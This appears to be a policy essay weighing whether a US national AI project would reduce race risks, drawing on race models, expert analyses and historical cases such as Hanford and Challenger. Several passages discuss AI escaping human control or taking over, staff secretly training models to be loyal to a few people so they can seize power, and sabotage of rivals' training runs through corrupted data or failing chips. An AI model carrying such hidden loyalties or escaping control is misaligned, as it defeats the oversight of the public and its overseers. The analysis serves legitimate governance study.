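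Suppose the leader is an American firm with a capability of 0.9. A second American firm has a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.4, which limits the leader's safety to the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The best Chinese firm has a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, which would allow a safety level of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. The leader is therefore hurrying because of its American rival. If the two American firms merge, safety rises to about 0.38, or to 0.30 if the merger also raises Chinese enmity to 1.

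Now suppose that the Chinese firm has a capability of 0.75. It limits the leader's safety to 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19, which is a tighter limit than any American rival imposes. Merging the American firms therefore leaves safety at 0.19. If Chinese enmity rises to 1, safety drops to 0.15.

The case for a national project therefore depends heavily on who is in second place. A country whose companies are well ahead of all foreign competitors can gain a lot by merging them. A country with a close foreign competitor gains little unless the merged project is more capable than its best member was. If pooling researchers and chips raised the American project's capability to 1, its lead in the second example would be 0.25, and it could maintain a safety level of 0.25 even at an enmity of 1.

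### When luck matters

In the 2016 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and each one's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where d is its score minus its rival's and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5, 73% if m is 10, and more than 99% if m is 50. As m increases without limit, the leader's safety level approaches its lead divided by enmity, as in the 2016 model.

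More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state that cuts its precautions can be surer of gaining from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent far more to speed it up. If AI follows the same course, rivalry between national projects would be most dangerous near the end of development.

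Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. A state that knows it is far behind may give up, but two states that know they are close will both cut precautions. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above that. So the finding that information is dangerous when enmity is high holds only when luck plays a small part.

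Cold War races illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone how capable the Soviets were, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. These cases were chosen to explain the model, so they do not test it.

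They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter as well, both states take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This change seems realistic for AI, since a model can escape during training at a laboratory that loses the race. It also makes rising enmity more harmful. When both sides contribute about equally to the risk, or the race is highly decisive, the race can become almost as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. Under those conditions, even a modest increase in enmity could outweigh the benefit of a merger.

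A long lead might not be safe either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap between competitors reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If the model is right, a merger that put one country far ahead of a bitter rival could increase the risk.

### Two governments deciding whether to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, assumes that two governments decide how fast their countries develop AGI and that companies follow. The model leaves out the number of firms, so its starting point is roughly the situation that nationalisation would create.

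Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit of A and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

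If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. It gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 10. Accelerating alone brings an expected advantage of 0.25 × 80 = 20, which exceeds c, so both countries accelerate and each ends up with 50 instead of 60.

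If c is 30, neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate. If both stay at the baseline, each can expect 60. But if either believes the other will accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it will lose 30 either way and accelerating gives it an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 30. This is a coordination game, in which trust can be enough to keep both countries cautious.

The difference between A and B has much the same effect as enmity. If turning AI into a government project raised the value of winning from 100 to 160, accelerating alone would bring an advantage of 35. That exceeds the cost of 30, so the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma. But a government that controls all its country's developers can make promises for all of them. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation also requires each country to be able to check what the other is doing.

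In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p. Each country earns C per round while both are cautious, and F if it accelerates alone. For countries that each stick to one pace, mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier figures and a cost of 10, the second bracket equals 10. If p is 0.9, the payoff from caution needs to be only about 1.1 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, it needs to be 10 higher. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is distant, and would be harder for a national project founded when AGI already looks close. If countries can respond to each other's past behaviour, the threat of permanent retaliation gives them another reason to be cautious, but only if they can detect cheating.

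### What the simpler models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a merged team no advantage from its members' combined resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume a fixed pool of resources that firms divide between speed and safety. As more firms share the pool, they devote more of it to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

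This supports consolidation, but only in some of the environments the authors consider, and the competitors they model are firms rather than hostile states. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both progress and safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). The authors also see merit in a public project that puts safety first and competes alongside private companies, because its caution could encourage theirs, and a government could try this without taking over the industry.

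None of the models so far lets a regulator set a minimum level of safety or a maximum speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares merging with a rule that limits how much computing power each laboratory uses to make its AI systems more capable. Laboratories in this model compete for a commercial prize, share the risk of catastrophe and keep their own computing power. The probability of catastrophe is 81% with four or five laboratories, 75% with three and 53% with two. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons matter more than the exact percentages.

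A common rule that maximised the three laboratories' joint profits would reduce the probability to 6%, far below what merging achieves. However, it would lengthen the final stage of development from 18 months to 69, which a government might not accept. If the rule could delay AI by no more than 12 months, the probability would be 47%, only slightly lower than with two unregulated laboratories.

Gan's model leaves out enmity but includes a parameter for how much a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning. In the model, two laboratories would be as reluctant to slow down as three if a head start counted about 1.7 times as much. That figure is close to the earlier finding that enmity must not double, though the models differ in most other ways. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes them and finds that a country that shows restraint alone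 is exposed to foreign progress, and that domestic pacing rules can raise global risk.

Real competitors can also change course as they learn what the others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, so two identical pairs of competitors could behave very differently.

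Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, two national projects could restrain each other without merging or signing a treaty, provided that both thought the danger was great enough. Secrecy would make this harder, because the longer a competitor can hide its progress, the further ahead it can get before the other responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. This is almost the reverse of the 2016 result, in which learning that a rival is close mainly gives a team a reason to cut corners, because each team makes only one decision and can't respond later if the rival tries to pull ahead.

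The models also assume that competitors know how much risk they are taking. AI developers don't, because they lack reliable tests of whether a model is safe. A team that wrongly thinks a precaution is unnecessary will skip it and move faster, so a race tends to favour whoever underestimates the danger most. Five teams are more likely than one to include a team that is badly mistaken. Merging them reduces that risk and lets their researchers check one another's work, but if the merged project's staff all make the same mistake, there may be no competitor to expose it.

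Governments can misjudge the risk too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on c, but acknowledge that real countries may not. In the illustration above, where reaching AGI first is worth 100, suppose one government puts the cost of catastrophe at 30 and the other puts it at 10. The less worried government will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the more worried one will accelerate too if it knows this.

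## How would rival countries respond to a national project?

In the race models, the length of the lead and the hostility between competitors are fixed. A national project could change both, and how much depends on how other governments react. China could speed up its own AI work, steal American AI models, try to sabotage the project or carry on as before.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider several of these reactions as they ask what would happen if the United States merged all its AGI projects, or shut down every one except the leader. China is the only foreign competitor they consider, because they see no plausible AGI developers outside the two countries. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project might still race one another and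 good regulation might have restrained the companies anyway. They are much less sure how it would affect the race with China.

### What a longer lead is worth

A single project could use all the American companies' chips on one model and so finish sooner. That would lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can pause for a while and still come first. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. That is when AI might first become able to escape human control, and when researchers would have the most useful models to study.

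Suppose that separate American companies would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 36. If pooling the American companies' chips cuts their time to 18 months, the lead grows from 12 months to 18, and the project could pause for a year and still be six months ahead. But if China responds by pooling its own chips and gets there in 28 months, the American lead is only ten months, shorter than the original 12. If bureaucracy also adds four months to the American project, the lead falls to six.

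Davidson and Hadshar list both reactions among the things that could go wrong. They add that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States, that fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas, and that China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They don't claim to know how these effects would balance.

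When the two posted their analysis on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that bureaucracy was a reason for a government project rather than against it, since a slow project would give safety researchers more time. The commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, until supporters of one very expensive design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, materials and computers, so its slow progress may have had little to do with centralisation. One of the pair who wrote the analysis found the commenter's position reasonable but disliked slowing down through incompetence, because the people in charge would also have difficult safety decisions to make. Unless China slows down too, each month of bureaucratic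 delay also shortens the lead by a month.

Even a long lead improves safety only if the government is willing to slow down and let the lead shrink. If politicians founded the project to beat China, they would struggle to explain why it should stop while China catches up. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument, since it applies even if China does nothing in response to the project.

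On the other hand, another commenter pointed out, and the authors agreed, that a single project is easier to halt than several. Halting five companies requires persuading five sets of managers or getting a law passed, while persuading the director or the president may be enough to halt one project. If the project's researchers saw a model behaving deceptively, they could investigate for as long as they needed without a domestic competitor overtaking them. This advantage is large compared with light regulation, but small compared with licensing of large training runs. It also depends on who is in charge, because if the president refuses to stop a single project, there is no other, more cautious company to set an example.

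Some people want a long lead for reasons beyond having more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner also wanted Washington to use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime. Amodei argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Both feared what an authoritarian government might do with superintelligence, including making its rule permanent. That fear is reasonable. If China will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, the United States would not prevent the danger by holding back, and a dictatorship would control the technology.

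Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a lot has to go right for this plan to work. China must not attack while it is falling behind, and it must then accept American terms unless the United States can disarm it without unacceptable harm. The American government must also care enough about safety to insist on it, whereas the Trump administration has talked of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The lead could also help someone set up a dictatorship in the United States.

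### Theft and what it would take to prevent it

A country loses its lead in AI if a rival can copy its work. A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because they are the numbers that training produces and anyone with enough chips can use them to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five keeps out a determined effort by a major state. If that is still roughly right, China could eliminate part of the American lead by stealing weights.

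A national project would probably be harder to steal from than a company, since it would have government protection and more money, and there would be fewer projects to target. A commenter on the Forethought analysis used invented figures to illustrate the advantage of having fewer targets. If Chinese hackers had a 50% chance of stealing the model weights from a single project, dividing their efforts among three might reduce their chance against each to 33%, but they would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a national project might be much larger than the companies it replaced. Three laboratories with 100 employees each could become a project with 1,000, any of whom might be a spy. They also thought that the government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

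The authors expect China to try harder to steal from a national project than from a company. One commenter objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever trained it. The authors replied that Beijing would infer from the decision to centralise that Washington considered AGI decisive and was going all out to get it. The commenter found this plausible, but added that China might draw a different conclusion from a project set up to make AI safe. The authors thought a project aimed at China much more likely, given how American politicians talk.

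Whether nationalisation would improve safety depends heavily on how rival countries respond. Any government can say that its project is about safety, so Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to what the project did, such as how many chips it bought, whether it shared safety research and whether it ever paused. A project that moved slowly might provoke China less than the current race between American companies, but its caution would have to be visible from outside.

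### The verdict on a single project

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power inside the United States rather than because of anything China might do. A single project would have no competitor with both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also face no competitive pressure to sell its best models, so it could keep them for itself. Its staff might secretly train those models to be loyal to a few people, who could then use them to seize power. Congress could impose checks, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them.

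This conclusion depends partly on how likely AI itself is to take control. The authors put the risk from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, but recognise that many people put it higher. One commenter who was more worried would rather have almost any group of people in charge than see humanity lose control. The authors replied that even then they would not be sure about centralising, because it might intensify the race with China and so increase that risk.

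The best reply in the comments argues that fewer projects would be safer even if nobody were racing, because each attempt to build AGI is a gamble and one bad result could be catastrophic. If each project has a 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, and the chances are independent, five projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one.

One of the authors answered that a single success might also protect everyone. A careful company could discover how to make AGI safe and share the method, or show regulators convincing evidence of a danger that others had denied. The author would therefore prefer five projects, two of which had solved the problem, to one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. The better choice depends on whether the two safe systems could protect people from the three unsafe ones. The author thought they probably could for the next few years, but that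 this might change once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. A later message in the same exchange ranks two projects above both one and six. If that is right, the government could get most of the safety benefit by reducing the number of developers without creating a monopoly.

Another proposal is a more limited national project that would carry out only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests. Several private companies would then adapt and sell its models. No American company would be racing to train a larger model, and the project could not use its position to control the market. However, China would still have a competitor to worry about.

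Barnett and Scher (2025) are more pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They judge that, compared with light regulation of private companies, a national project would reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists and others from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. The risk of losing control of AI would stay high, and the risks of war and of a harmful regime becoming permanent would each rise from medium to high. But in the project they consider, the United States races for control of AI worldwide. A project whose leaders were free to go slowly might carry a lower risk of losing control, and perhaps of war.

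### Sabotage as a deterrent

China could also try to stop the project by force or stealth. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would do so if a rival came close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that the rival will either lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate every other country. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states have reason to disable the project before it is finished.

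The paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which no country rushes to build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to cripple the attempt. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

The attacks could start with spies reading the developers' messages. A bribed or blackmailed employee might then corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the developers might mistake the damage for a bug. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They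 also doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and would not protect against disloyal employees.

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to the Manhattan Project for AI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress. It describes a desert compound, visible to satellites, with the stated aim of building superintelligence and a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals. It argues that China would not wait for the project to succeed, and that the typical result would be extreme escalation.

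Most of this reasoning applies to private companies too. A superintelligence belonging to OpenAI would alarm Chinese generals about as much as one belonging to the Pentagon, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The motive for sabotage would therefore exist without nationalisation, but nationalisation could strengthen it by making American intentions look more hostile. Nationalisation might also concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack would do more damage.

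If the threat of sabotage worked, it could reduce the race to the bottom. Both countries would have to go slowly, and each could demand inspections in return for not sabotaging the other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this would delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations, and that inspections would eventually replace the threats.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable, because it requires each country to be able to see what the other is building and interfere with it. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to keep out terrorists but let in foreign governments. This conflicts with one of the main arguments for a national project, that it could keep Chinese spies out. If it did, China would know much less about how close the project was to finishing and would lose its milder ways of slowing it down.

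Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government left with only missiles for sabotage might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. They add that deterrence works only if every important leader believes the threat, and that one who doesn't could blunder into a war. They also argue that better algorithms will eventually let developers train dangerous models without enormous data centres, so sabotage can only buy time. They still don't reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which is more dangerous.

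History offers only loose comparisons for whether China would attack a US national project. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders are also less likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction now that Amodei and others in the industry are publicly asking for a slowdown.

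*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, called Intelligence Rising, in which players compete to develop radically transformative AI. The country that was behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the country in the lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that without a treaty guaranteeing its independence, a country may see the other side's AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. The game is weak evidence about the probability of a real war, because "regularly" doesn't specify how often conflict occurred and players don't face the real consequences of ordering a strike. It does suggest that people who take superintelligence seriously can convince themselves to attack. It also suggests that a promise about what the winner will do could matter as much as the length of the lead.

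### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs used to justify a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If both are true, as Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, a nuclear-armed rival that sees itself losing has good reason to attack. Losing control of an AI strong enough to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic, and such an AI would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, leaving little time to work out how to control it. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

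If China can spy on the project, it can copy the research and keep up, but if it can't, it may feel that an attack is its only option. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay hidden, though this is unlikely because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. China might believe that it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

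They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, the coordination game from the RAND model, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind, then change the payoffs. They lower the value of both countries racing because of the risks, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. The table gives one country's payoffs under each view. The numbers are illustrative and mainly show which outcomes a country would prefer.

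| What happens | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. In the middle column, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races, so even a small doubt about the rival would make it race. The revised payoffs therefore don't establish that holding back is the better choice.

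Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does, so racing is worth 1 to the United States. If the United States holds back, it gets 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races. Holding back is then better if it has more than a one in three chance of keeping China out of the race. They expect inspections, sanctions and cooperation on safety research to improve that chance.

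Rival countries also have reasons to doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. A country may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and theft or sabotage could stop it from getting that far ahead. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could keep nuclear weapons safe even from a superintelligence. If he is right, being second is much less frightening than advocates of racing suppose, and China would have less reason to attack. A national project would then be less dangerous, but the military reason for founding one would also be weaker.

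Racing also makes safety research harder. If AI development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaced it. Much of their work is testing whether models are too dangerous to use, and these tests achieve little if nobody is willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that laws, treaties and public debate take time, no matter how good AI becomes.

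The weakness of "The Manhattan Trap" is that a government can accept most of its argument and still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, which is why they emphasise inspections that could confirm that neither side was cheating.

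### Is China racing?

Much therefore depends on what China is doing now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet in a race to AGI. Their evidence was that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. On China, they relied on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no sign in its public statements, or in public information about its investment and use of resources, that it was pursuing such a race.

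Rendall and colleagues took much the same view in October 2026. They saw none of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and no obvious public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when politicians fear falling behind. American policy hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

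This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two papers share two authors and both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, which makes them closer to one judgement than two. They describe what China does in public, and a government with a secret project would try to hide it, though it could probably hide its intentions more easily than its data centres. China may also be holding back because it lacks the chips to compete, in which case it might start racing as soon as it had enough. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

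The free models are harder to reconcile with a race for dominance. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to keep its companies' best work at home. But a country in second place may give its models away to win users and weaken the leader's business, and Beijing could order its companies to stop releasing them at any time.

If China isn't racing, an American national project could do a great deal of harm by persuading it to start. In the trust dilemma, China's best reply to an American race is to race as well. If China is already going as fast as it can, the project would do much less of this harm, and the benefit of ending the rivalry between American companies would count for more. The available evidence suggests that China isn't racing, but it isn't conclusive and could go out of date within months. Before merging its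 companies, the United States would want to know whether China was concentrating its chips in a few sites, restricting its researchers' travel or withdrawing its best models from public release. Chinese officials would presumably look for the same signs in the United States, and a national project would probably produce all of them.

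## Have governments kept higher safety standards than companies in other dangerous work?

A national project would put officials in charge of dangerous work and free them from commercial competition. Since the 1940s, governments have made plutonium, licensed reactors, launched astronauts and sent nuclear submarines to sea. If commercial competition were the main reason people cut corners, these programmes should have been unusually careful. One was, but others exposed thousands of people to radiation without telling them.

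### Plutonium and the arms race

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for American bombs from 1944. Fuel fresh from a reactor contains a lot of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so operators could get rid of nearly all of it by letting the fuel cool for three months before dissolving the fuel to extract the plutonium.

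After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials wanted a way to monitor Soviet plutonium production. On 2 December, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, deliberately released radioactive gas from Hanford in an experiment called the Green Run. According to In Time and Place's *Plutonium Production*, they cooled the fuel for 16 days, as the Soviets were doing, instead of the usual 90 to 100. About a quarter of the iodine-131 is left after 16 days, compared with less than 0.05% after 90.

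The Green Run experiment was the largest single release of iodine-131 in Hanford's history, and the iodine reached vegetation as far away as Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Gizmodo reports that vegetation in communities near Hanford had ten to hundreds of times the permissible concentration. The AEC did not warn the public, and local people learned of the experiment only in the 1980s, when journalists and campaigners went through declassified documents.

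The Green Run accounted for only about 1% of the iodine-131 that Hanford released. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* puts the total at over 750,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity), and the usual estimate for the Green Run is around 8,000. Most of the rest escaped in 1945, when operators shortened the cooling time to get plutonium to the bomb designers sooner. Shortening it is a clear example of a government lowering a safety standard because of a race. The harm to people is less clear, since a study ordered by Congress found no link between Hanford's releases and thyroid disease. Nobody disputes that Hanford's waste tanks also leaked. The magazine Distillations reports that 67 of them have leaked, or probably leaked, about a million gallons into the soil.

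The Soviet plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, did far more harm. It opened in 1948 to supply plutonium for the first Soviet bombs, and its managers dumped liquid waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* reports that the plant released 76 million cubic metres of waste containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, about 95% of which entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* links about 20 of 50 recorded leukaemia deaths among the riverside residents to radiation. In 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

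Mayak's workers also received larger average external doses than the Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, and much larger doses than workers at Hanford. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes this to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, so rivalry was not the only cause. But the Soviet Union had started the nuclear race behind, and it was unwilling to wait until it understood the hazard.

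The parallel with a national AI project is fairly close on secrecy, which let officials at both plants put the risk on people who did not know about it and so could not object. The parallel is weaker on who gets hurt. Leaders in Moscow were not exposed to the polluted water of the Techa, whereas an AI that escaped human control could endanger the people who built it and the politicians who paid for it. That gives them a stronger reason to be careful, provided they believe the danger is real.

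### A regulator with something to promote

The AEC was also responsible for civilian nuclear power. A 1954 law required it both to encourage companies to build reactors and to protect the public from those reactors, so its commissioners had to judge the safety of an industry they were trying to create.

In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked scientists to update a 1957 estimate of what the worst reactor accident could do. The new figures were much worse, partly because reactors had become larger, and the commission did not publish them until 1973. In tests with a small model reactor around the end of 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core. The AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling in 1971 and kept licensing plants. Public hearings that began in 1972 showed that some of the government's own experts doubted the rules were strict enough, and the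 commission tightened them at the end of 1973.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved the promotion of nuclear power to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

No reactor accident of the AEC's era is known to have killed a member of the public, so the case against the commission rests on the risks it took and the information it withheld. Separating regulation from promotion also didn't solve every problem. About half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, under the new regulator, the NRC, and the presidential inquiry into the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the agency.

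There is some evidence that scrutiny was worth the delay. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of licensing in this period, finds that reactors with longer licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The longer reviews could have made these reactors safer, but they may have been more common for newer designs that would have been safer anyway.

Outsiders had a say in the licensing of civilian nuclear plants but never had one at Hanford. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen, 1979) examined plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major impact. The government's weapons plants stayed largely outside this system. Congress did not make federal sites comply with all state and local hazardous-waste laws until 1992, more than 40 years after the Green Run.

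A department that both ran a national AI project and certified its models would have almost the same conflict of interest as the AEC had. The conflict could be worse, because an AEC official who delayed a reactor licence mostly upset a utility, whereas an official who delayed a national AI project would be holding up the government's own work.

### NASA's launch schedule

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. A private contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, but NASA ran the programme and decided when to launch. Presidential policy made the shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian missions, so NASA had hardly any domestic competition.

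NASA was still under pressure to fly often. It had sold the shuttle to politicians as a cheap and routine way into space, which depended on frequent flights. Congress and the White House encouraged this, and the European rocket Ariane was competing with the shuttle to launch commercial satellites. In 1985, NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system, and NASA would probably have failed to make the 15 planned for 1986. Some employees were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the disaster, fatigue contributed to a serious incident with another shuttle's liquid oxygen, less than five minutes before its scheduled lift-off. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that the crews of two later flights would have had only 31 and 33 hours in the simulator,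 which he called "ridiculous".

The O-rings had shown signs of trouble for two years. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a problem with the O-rings in this type of joint, but more than half of the next sixteen did. Because those shuttles came back safely, managers at NASA and Thiokol came to treat the damage as "an acceptable flight risk", in the commission's words (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work appears in a NASA history volume (2006), calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly get away with breaking a rule start to see breaking it as normal.

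NASA had safety staff who should have spotted the trend, but many reported to the managers whose work they were checking. The agency's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring project offices to report many safety problems to the managers above them.

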